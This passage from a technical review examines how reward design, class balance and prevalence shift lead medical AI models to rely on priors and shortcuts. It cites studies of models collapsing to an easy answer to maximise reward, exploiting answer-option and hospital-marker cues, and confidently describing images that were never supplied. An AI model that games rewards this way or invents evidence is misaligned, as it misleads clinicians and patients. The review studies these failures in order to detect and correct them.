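However, the gain is small at 95% prevalence, where reading the test improves the Brier score by only 0.012 per patient, compared with 0.16 if half the patients had the disease. If each reading carried a penalty of even 0.02 points, the model would do better to skip the test in the clinic. A proper score gives a model some incentive to read the test, but the incentive is weakest when a strong prior lets the model do well without it.

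A developer who also needs a definite answer can give 1 point for a correct one and subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence. The Bayesian model then averages 0.9145 points per patient, compared with 0.9025 for always saying yes with 95% confidence and 0.8645 for following the test with honest confidence (99.4% in a yes, 32% in a no). The reward therefore encourages the model to read the test without encouraging it to believe every result.

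### A trial with chest X-rays

In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a small vision-language model to judge whether chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities, such as a collapsed lung. The model started with a probability and could call a tool for more evidence before settling on a final one. Its reward was the negative Brier score of that final probability, and it received no points for calling the tool.

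The researchers did add a rule about process, though. If the model never called the tool, they reset its final probability to the starting value, so a confident claim without evidence had no effect on the score. After training, the model called the tool in 38.5% of cases, up from 23.5%, and its Brier score improved from 0.442 to 0.403. Without the tool, its Brier score was 0.491.

This is weak evidence that the reward trained the model to examine X-rays. The evidence in these results was a score that another model had produced and calibrated in advance. When the tool analyzed the image itself, the trained model scored 0.499 (lower is better), slightly worse than with no tool. A baseline that checked nothing scored 0.401, with no explanation of how it worked. A model that assigned 50% to every image would have scored 0.25, far better than any of these. The experiment does show that a model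 can learn to request evidence more often when only its final probability is rewarded, provided that unsupported claims cannot raise that reward.

### Penalizing wrong answers and allowing "I don't know"

A model that has to choose between yes and no loses nothing by guessing. Developers can change this by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it should answer only if

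p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 4 it is 80%. A model that has only the 95% base rate to go on should keep answering yes until the penalty λ exceeds 19. A smaller penalty can still have an effect, because the model can also read the test.

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Best total without the test | Best total with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 945 | 945 |
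| 1 | 50% | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 83% | 700 | 830 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 760 |
| 50 | 98% | 0 (never answers) | 605 |

Once λ exceeds about 2.1, the model scores best by reading the test, saying yes after a positive result and saying "I don't know" after a negative one. Between 2.1 and 19, saying yes without reading the test still scores better than not answering, but reading the test scores better than either. The gains are the same as when errors were weighted unequally earlier, because "I don't know" now takes the place of "no." The developer still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is, but can state that decision openly as λ.

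### Abstaining and searching in EchoSpec

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) proves the threshold rule for search agents and uses it in training. The agents answer questions that take several searches of Wikipedia. To test them, the researchers either add up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection the agents search, or delete the passage that states the answer, in which case the agent should abstain. Ordinary training scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention (λ = 0), so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. This training cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

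In their own training, Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so an agent that has found the passage should answer if it is more than about 9% confident. But the agent earns a full point for abstaining when the passage is missing, and only 0.25 for a correct answer if it never retrieved the passage. If it has not found the passage and thinks there is a 10% chance that the passage is missing, abstaining is worth 0.1 on average, so it should answer only if it is more than about 57% confident. The reward also includes a bonus for finding relevant pages, so EchoSpec combines the penalty for wrong answers with the kind of process reward described in the previous section.

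Before this training, the agent learned from examples of successful searches. A larger model produced these examples using hints about which articles to look up, which the researchers then removed. The table shows how much each part contributed. Its first two columns come from tests with eight copies of the false claim, and the first column includes only questions the agent had answered correctly without those copies.

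| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Switched to the false claim | Found the true passage | Abstained when the passage was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| Examples only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec reward only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 32.5% |
| Examples and EchoSpec reward | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| The same, but with λ = 0 | 29.3% | 28.7% | 20.6% |

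Removing the penalty roughly halved abstention but barely affected how often the agent found the passage or believed the false claim. Giving full credit for correct answers without the passage also made little difference. The agent learned when to decline to answer from the penalty, but its searching depended on the examples. Without the examples, the same reward left the agent as easy to fool as one trained on correct answers alone. Reinforcement learning can make a behavior more common only if the model sometimes tries it, and the untrained agent seldom searched past the false copies.

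The agent was also not very good at recognizing when to abstain. It declined 37.6% of questions when the passage was missing and 27.8% when it was available. On seven ordinary sets of questions, 47.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 37.2% for the agent trained on correct answers alone. But it answered fewer questions, so it was right on 34.9% of all questions, compared with 36.5% for the other agent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

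Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can also cancel the developer's choice of λ. It takes several attempts at a question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six attempts out of eight are wrong and score −λ, while two abstain and score 0. The average is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is 0.43λ, so λ cancels, and each abstention gets a value of +1.73 whether λ is 0.1 or 19. With λ at 0.1, this version of GRPO drove abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the division.

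### Balancing the training cases

Developers can change the cases instead of the reward. If half the training patients are healthy, always saying yes is right only half the time, while following the test is right 90% of the time. An ordinary reward for correct answers then favors following the test. Removing questions that a model can guess from a benchmark serves a similar purpose in evaluation.

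Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, tested balancing while training a 4-billion-parameter model to classify long documents. One task was to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would be readmitted. The true rate was 22%, but after reinforcement learning without balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Its macro-F1, a performance measure that gives every class equal weight, was 0.620 before reinforcement learning, 0.586 after reinforcement learning without balancing and 0.652 after reinforcement learning with balancing.

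Balancing made almost no difference on two other tasks. On contracts, where the model had to judge whether a clause supported a statement, it scored slightly higher without balancing (0.857) than with it (0.851). The rarest class there made up only 11% of cases, so rarity alone does not explain the collapse on readmissions. A likelier explanation is that the contracts contained better evidence, since an untrained model scored 0.743 on them but only 0.517 on readmissions. This fits the break-even rule, by which the most common answer wins when the evidence is weak compared with the prior.

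The model that had collapsed to "no readmission" still scored higher than the balanced model on how well its explanations agreed with the recorded risk factors (0.080 versus 0.057). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its mostly negative answers, which are easier to support. A developer who rewarded well-supported explanations might therefore have preferred the collapsed model.

Classes with equal numbers of cases can still influence training unequally, because a case adds nothing to GRPO training when every attempt at it gets the same reward, and such cases may be more common in one class. With balanced batches alone, the model swung between overpredicting one class and overpredicting the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore drew extra cases from each class and kept those on which attempts got different rewards, which let training reach its peak three to five times faster.

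Balancing the mix of cases is harder when the answer is a whole report. Normal scans far outnumber abnormal ones in chest X-ray collections, and Zhang, Malon and colleagues argue in *EditGRPO* (2025) that a model can maximize its reward by writing "No abnormality" every time. Their model averaged 0.17 on clinical measures when trained with plain GRPO, compared with 0.44 when trained on radiologists' reports. Because a report can mention any number of findings, they doubted that developers could balance all of them at once. They corrected half of the model's attempts by adding sentences from the true report or substituting them for the model's own, which raised the average to 0.47.

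The imbalance was probably not the only reason for the collapse. When the model learned from radiologists' reports before reinforcement learning, plain GRPO scored 0.42 on the same imbalanced collection, and a version that did not divide by the standard deviation scored 0.45. As with EchoSpec, a model that could already do the task was much less likely to default to the easy answer.

Training on a lopsided mix can even suppress abilities a model already has. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on labeled pictures with many examples of some classes and few of others. The models often became worse at recognizing the rare classes than they had been before this training. Recognition of rare aircraft types was 34.3%, but it rose to 77.7% when the researchers removed the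 part of the model's computation that training had added. The model could still recognize these aircraft, but its learned bias toward common types had suppressed that ability.

Repeating the rare examples until each class appeared equally often recovered part of the loss. On a set of bird pictures, recognition of rare species rose from 40.8% to 57.4%, and the average over all species rose from 66.2% to 74.1%. Each rare species had only one training picture, and the improvement came from changing the mix without adding new pictures.

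### Putting the base rate back

The main objection to balanced training is that it teaches the wrong base rate. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people follows a test that is right for 90% of each group. Among 1,000 real patients, it will diagnose the disease in 108, of whom only 9 have it. In the clinic, where only 50 of 1,000 patients are healthy, the same model will classify 140 as healthy.

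If the model states probabilities, Bayes' rule provides a correction. Dividing the model's odds by the prior odds in training leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the prior odds in use gives the right odds for the new population:

odds in use = odds stated by the model × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

With balanced training, the prior odds are 1 to 1. After a negative result, the model's probability of disease is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The clinic's prior odds are 19 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 9, or 68%. For the disease that affects 1% of patients, a positive result gives odds of 9 to 1 in balanced training, but the corrected odds in use are 9 to 99, or 8.3%. For hospital readmissions, with a true rate of 22%, a predicted probability of 70% becomes about 40%, so the more likely answer changes from yes to no.

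Balanced training rewards the model for learning what the test result means, and this correction restores the base rate when someone uses the answer. In the clinic, the corrected model gives the same answers and probabilities as the Bayesian model. Developers can also apply this kind of correction to existing models. Ben Baruch and colleagues cite 2021 work by Menon and others that corrects a classifier for its training mix when it is used.

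The formula requires the right prevalence and a model whose probabilities were accurate for its training mix. It also assumes that sick patients in training resemble sick patients in use, and likewise for healthy ones. Keeping only the cases on which a model's attempts disagree violates this assumption, because it fills each class with unusually hard cases. Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers also doesn't reward accurate probabilities. A developer who trained a model this way would have to adjust its probabilities on a sample of ordinary patients before applying the formula. If the model gives only a yes or no, the formula has no probability to correct.

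## Whether a prior-driven model survives a change in prevalence

Suppose the clinic becomes better known, and doctors start sending patients there on much weaker suspicion. The share who have the disease falls from 95% to 50%. Always saying yes then gets only 500 of 1,000 answers right, down from 950. Following the test still gets 900 right, because it is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. (If a test did better on one group, its accuracy would change with the mix, but would always stay between the two rates.)

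A model that reads the test results can still fail when prevalence changes if it keeps the old prior. After a negative result, the Bayesian model still puts the probability of disease at 68%, although the true figure is now 10%, so it answers yes. It also gets 500 right. With the new prevalence, it answers no after a negative result and gets 900 right.

Telling a model that ignores the test about the new prevalence helps much less. It has to give every patient the same answer, so the share of the larger group is the best it can do:

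| Prevalence | Always yes | Same answer for everyone, knowing the prevalence | Follow the test | Bayes' rule, knowing the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 950 | 900 | 950 |
| 80% | 800 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 900 | 950 |

A clinic may not know whether prevalence has changed. Always saying yes gets 50 more answers right per 1,000 than following the test if prevalence is still 95%, but 400 fewer if it has dropped to 50%. Following the test therefore gets more answers right on average when the chance of such a drop exceeds one in nine.

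### How the answers can reveal a change

After the change in prevalence, the number of positive test results falls from 860 to 500 per 1,000, and anyone who counts them will notice within a few dozen patients. A model that always outputs yes does so for every patient before and after the change, so the clinic learns of the problem only when somebody checks the diagnoses.

The share of positive results also gives an estimate of the new prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

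prevalence = (share of positive results + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the clinic, if 86% of tests are positive, the estimated prevalence is 0.76/0.8, or 95%. If 50% are positive, it is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. A model that always says yes is equivalent to a test with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, because such a test is positive just as often for healthy people as for sick ones.

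With 1,000 patients and a test whose error rates are well measured, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. It is much less precise if those rates are uncertain. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The formula lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

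Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of possible answers. They tabulate how often a model gives each answer for each true class, then work out which mix of classes would produce its current answers. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate. But its estimate gets worse as the model gets worse at telling the classes apart, and it fails if the model can't tell them apart at all.

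The Bayesian model's yes-or-no answers would also hide the change, but its probabilities would reveal it. They should average 95%, the same as the prior, but they average 84% once half the results are negative. Using 84% as the new prior and repeating the calculation gives 67%, then 57%, and eventually 50%. A model that uses the evidence and outputs probabilities can therefore correct its own prior, as long as the test still works as before.

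### A drop in prevalence at a real hospital

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts kidney injury after heart surgery. In the American records used to build it, 76.2% of patients had such an injury, compared with 28.1% of 395 cases at a hospital in Wuxi, China. A model that predicted an injury for every patient would have been correct 76% of the time in the American records and 28% of the time in Wuxi.

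At its original threshold, the model detected 79 of the 111 injuries in Wuxi (71.2%) and correctly cleared 73.6% of the other patients, so it was right about 73% of the time. Someone who knew the new prevalence could have predicted "no injury" for everyone and been right 72% of the time, but would have missed every injury.

The model's probabilities were far too high in Wuxi. They needed to come down by 2.11 in log odds, and the difference in prevalence alone accounts for 2.10 of that, so the correction for prevalence described in the previous section would have removed nearly all of the error. This suggests that the relation between the patients' records and their injuries held in Wuxi.

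### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

Models can also learn a prior that depends on where a case comes from. In the classic study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

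AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. On the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, a rule that used only the name of the hospital had an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined set, but much of its apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana.

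To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new X-rays from these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
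| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the model did better on new patients from those hospitals but tended to do worse elsewhere. An ordinary test on new patients from the same hospitals would have favored the model that scored 0.899, but that model scored 0.641 in Indiana, the lowest of the five. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

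Removing the hospital's name would not have helped, because a network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed which hospital it came from. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model built for a single hospital can therefore also learn a prior from the scanner, and that prior can stop holding when the hospital moves its scanners.

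More recent models still pick up such clues. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered information about a chest X-ray's source from a model's internal representation of the image. The method that removed the most source information also reduced the model's usefulness the most. However, they had no verified hospital labels, and a model can contain information about an X-ray's source without using it to make diagnoses.

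### COVID-19 models that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, many cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

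DeGrave and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the collections it was trained on and 0.76 on images from Spain. They then trained a second model on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. The second model generalized no better. Its AUC was 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first model's collections.

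They also edited individual images. When they pasted the left-right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised it. In these cases the model's answer depended on the image, but on parts that give no information about the lungs. Under the definitions used here, the answer still came from a prior about where such images come from.

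Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut, because some work in both places. For example, a model might infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, and COVID-19 might be more common in one sex at both hospitals. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gives a similar example of a model that infers that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to be ill. He calls that shortcut unexpected and hard for a doctor to see, but does not call it wrong. He also thought that these COVID-19 models were rarely, if ever, used clinically.

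Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. These differences appeared in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Reinforcement learning and new hospitals

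These older models learned from labeled images. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding correct answers causes similar trouble. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 2,000 worked examples from a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 more X-rays, rewarding the model for how well its list of findings matched the recorded one. The table gives the model's macro-F1 on two sets of about 500 X-rays each.

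| Stage | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After the worked examples | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.346 | 0.243 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on CheXpert, which uses the same labeling scheme as the training data, but erased the earlier gain on NIH, which uses a different one. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model learned more about the labeling scheme than about radiology from the reward.

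The title overstates this result. Training never raised the model's CheXpert score above its starting point, and the test sets are small. The effects of changes in labels, hospitals and prevalence can't be separated, and nobody checked whether the model had stopped using the images. Berger and colleagues also point to NV-Reason, a larger project's model, which fell from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on NIH. Its training did not carry over well, but 0.297 is practically equal to the best NIH score in the comparison, so the training did not leave it worse off than the other models.

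In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used test sets with equal numbers of each class, so prevalence cannot explain their results. Reinforcement learning on scans of abdominal organs often improved accuracy on the same organs seen from other angles, but the gain was smaller on chest X-rays and almost absent on microscope slides and eye scans. Rewards made the model more reliable at what it could already do, mainly on images similar to those it was trained on.

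Training that ties answers to the evidence sometimes holds up better on new data. CIPO's advantage mostly carried over to new sets of questions, as described earlier. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026), such training more than doubled a small model's score for locating things in surgical videos from one unseen source, from 33.9 to 72.5. A supervised model nearly seven times as large scored 42.0. The gain at another unseen hospital was much smaller (33.3 to 38.9), and at two others, most scores for recognizing what was happening did not change significantly. The benefit was largest when a model had to locate something in the picture, where a good guess is least likely to succeed.

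### When the evidence changes instead

The test's accuracy can also change while the patients stay the same. Suppose 80% of the clinic's patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 answers, following the test gets 900 right and always saying yes gets 800. The clinic then buys a cheaper scanner, and the test is right for only 70% of patients with the disease and 70% of those without it. Following the test now gets 700 right, 100 fewer than a model that always says yes without using the scan.

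*MVC-Bench* (2026) notes that eye photographs vary with the camera and tissue slides with the stain. Medical evidence can also change with the patients. If doctors refer people on weaker suspicion, the sick ones may have milder disease, which the test detects less often. The change at the start of this section could therefore easily lower sensitivity along with prevalence. Documents can also become less reliable, as when the EchoSpec researchers planted copies of a false claim.

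The losses can be large even without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution, the second extending almost a year later than the first. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a similar loss for a model that predicts long stays in intensive care after bypass surgery. At outside hospitals, the model's average prediction was within 5% of the true rate, but it was worse at telling patients apart, with its AUC falling from 0.774 to 0.645. The opposite happened with kidney injuries in Wuxi.

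A new prior can't restore a model's ability to tell diagnoses apart. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), researchers moved models from magnified images of skin lesions to ordinary clinical photographs, and the models could no longer do this well. A method that lists every diagnosis it cannot rule out listed nearly all five for each patient.

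Lipton and colleagues formally distinguish the two kinds of change. In *label shift*, the share of patients who are sick changes, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Label shift hurts a constant answer and any model with an outdated prior. A change in how sick or healthy patients look hurts a model in proportion to how much it relies on the evidence, and does not affect a constant answer's accuracy.

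The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose prevalence is still 95%, but the new scanner has cut the test's accuracy to 70% for both groups. The share of positive results falls from 86% to 68%. Someone who assumed the test's accuracy was unchanged and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula would conclude that prevalence had fallen to 72.5%. If they gave this figure to the Bayesian model, it would start answering no after negative results, and its correct answers would drop from 950 to 700. The signal that makes an evidence-driven model easier to monitor can therefore lead to a harmful correction.

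### What a deployer needs to know

Some changes in prevalence don't require a new policy. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes text classifiers that answered only when they were confident enough. After a moderate change in the mix of classes, one model's error rate on the questions it answered rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on one dataset and from 3.1% to 3.9% on another. In the clinic, if prevalence fell from 95% to 92%, always saying yes would still be slightly more accurate.

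A deployer who wants to rely on the prior needs to know that local prevalence will stay above the break-even point, which is 90% for this test. The model's answers can't show whether it has, so someone has to confirm the diagnoses of a random sample of patients periodically. A sample of 100 is more than enough to distinguish a prevalence of 95% from one of 50%.

Relying on the test requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity on local patients and equipment, which take more work to measure than prevalence. If prevalence is still 95%, a random sample of 100 patients contains only about five healthy ones, so finding 100 healthy patients would take about 2,000 confirmed diagnoses. Even then, the specificity estimate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Specificity is therefore hardest to measure in clinics with high prevalence, where relying on the prior is also most tempting.

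The developer's thresholds and calibration are a poor substitute for local checks. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examined models that detect pneumonia in children's X-rays. On the test data, thresholds chosen on the validation data gave a balanced accuracy 0.083 lower, on average, than the best possible thresholds. Recalibrating on the validation data barely reduced calibration error on the test data (from 0.172 to 0.169) and increased it in 9 of 26 runs.

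Software can estimate a model's accuracy from cases without confirmed diagnoses, but only by assuming that some things have stayed the same. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one such tool and reports that it handles changes in prevalence fairly well but offers no guarantees under arbitrary change. The paper recommends human review or new labels when estimated accuracy falls too low, when confidence measures disagree, or when the estimated prevalence moves far from its old value.

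Human review also has limits. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that passes doubtful scans to a radiologist. On 614 images from an outside collection, the underlying model correctly cleared only 57.1% of benign nodules. The system sent 514 of the images (83.7%) to radiologists and advised against a biopsy for only six patients, none of whom had cancer.

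## Whether anyone can tell that the evidence was used

Developers who want to reward or penalize the use of evidence need a way to measure it. Answers alone can't show whether a model used the evidence, since the clinic's Bayesian and always-yes models give identical ones. A tester can read a model's written reasoning, or can remove, swap or corrupt the evidence and see what changes.

### Reading the stated reasoning

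The easiest check is to read the model's explanation and see whether it mentions the evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed that this proves little when the evidence is an image. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest available in late 2025. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With added instructions of the kind evaluations often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

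Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage*. Some mirages contained license plate numbers and expiration dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis.

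The explanations that models write when there is no image read like those they write about real images. Someone who has the image can catch a false description, but an accurate description doesn't show that the model based its answer on what it described. A reader without the image can't even tell whether there was one.

### Removing the evidence

A stronger check is to hide the evidence and ask the same question. Asadi and colleagues did this with four models and six sets of questions about images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images or videos were hidden. The share varied from 60% to 99% between sets and was highest for medical questions.

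This ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the sets consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with the images and guesses at random without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its original accuracy.

The researchers also report that, for every model and set, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. Their counts from a later step don't entirely fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so images added about 37 points, more than its accuracy without them.

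How the tester asks the question also affects the score. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three question sets they tried than when they said nothing. On one set covering 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects and worse in 5 when they said nothing. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they did not establish the mechanism. People who build benchmarks often ask models to guess to find questions that don't need the image, and this result suggests that they miss many of them.

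A low score without the image can mean that a model depends on the image or that it is unwilling to guess. Topol (2026) co-authored a set of stress tests, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, and reported that they found faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations in leading medical models. One test in the study's preprint used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* chosen because they required the image. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 37.7%, still well above the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often declined to answer.

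The same tests show how much the wrong answer options can help a model guess the right one. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. GPT-5 had evidently been using the original options to guess, but it could also use the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5, a language model with only 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA. ReXVQA is the largest collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with about 573,000 in its training set. On unseen test questions, the model outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference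 explanations.

The comparison is less fair to the radiologists than it sounds. The small model was trained on hundreds of thousands of questions written in the same way as the test, and could learn which answers usually went with which wording. The result doesn't suggest that the model could help a patient. It got the best score without being able to read an X-ray, so a high score on this test is not evidence of that ability.

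Later models can also answer many medical image questions without the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested GPT-5.4 on 7,706 questions from six collections. It answered 73.3% correctly with everything available, 61.6% without the images, and 32.1% when it saw only the answer options. Thirteen setups of open models averaged 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them.

These results are better evidence about the questions than about the models. If a model gets a question right with and without the image, the image was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there. Asadi and colleagues make the same point and do not claim that models never use images. The clinic's Bayesian model would likewise keep its 95% accuracy without the test results.

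### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean existing benchmarks, called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers every question without the image. The tester deletes any question that at least one model got right, then compares the models, with images, on the rest. When the researchers applied this to three models and three benchmarks, only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

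| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 was 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro before cleaning and about 1 point behind it afterwards.

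But the procedure also deletes many good questions. Suppose a question has five options and nobody can answer it without the image. If three models guess independently and at random, there is a 49% chance that at least one is right, in which case the procedure deletes the question. Asadi and colleagues accept that the scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

The remaining questions are also an unusual selection, because every model got them wrong without the image. A model that keeps the same answers after seeing the images scores zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the microscopy questions, below the 20% that random guessing would get with five options. In the clinic, the tester would delete all 950 sick patients because of the always-yes model. On the remaining 50, following the test would get 45 right, and the Bayesian model would get none. B-Clean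 is therefore good at exposing models that never change their answers in response to the evidence, but it can't show whether they were wrong not to.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang and colleagues tried to repair questions as well as delete them. The correct option is often the longest, which can give it away, so in 306 questions of this kind they lengthened one or two wrong options and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on average across 17 setups, and models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often. Two other kinds of repair, to 101 questions each, lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 4.8 points. These edits are better evidence than a simple removal test because they show which cue the models were using, although the new wording may also have made the wrong options more plausible.

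The researchers then assembled 1,000 questions, from which they had removed or repaired known shortcuts. Accuracy without the images was only 5.2%. The repairs can't fully explain such a low score, because a model with no useful cues should still get about 20% of these questions right by chance. The researchers had also selected questions that were difficult and depended on the image, which favors questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Refusals to answer without an image may have lowered the score further.

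Accuracy with the image and the full question was only 26.6%, so results on the new set don't show much visual reasoning either. Models did slightly better, at 28.5%, when the researchers hid the question text and left only the image and the options. In a sample of 300 wrong answers from three models, a language-model judge found that the question text had contributed to the error in 32. A panel of medical experts also examined 70 errors and blamed 29 mainly on a fault in the question or its data. Selecting questions that models get wrong without an image can therefore also select faulty questions.

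### Swapping the evidence

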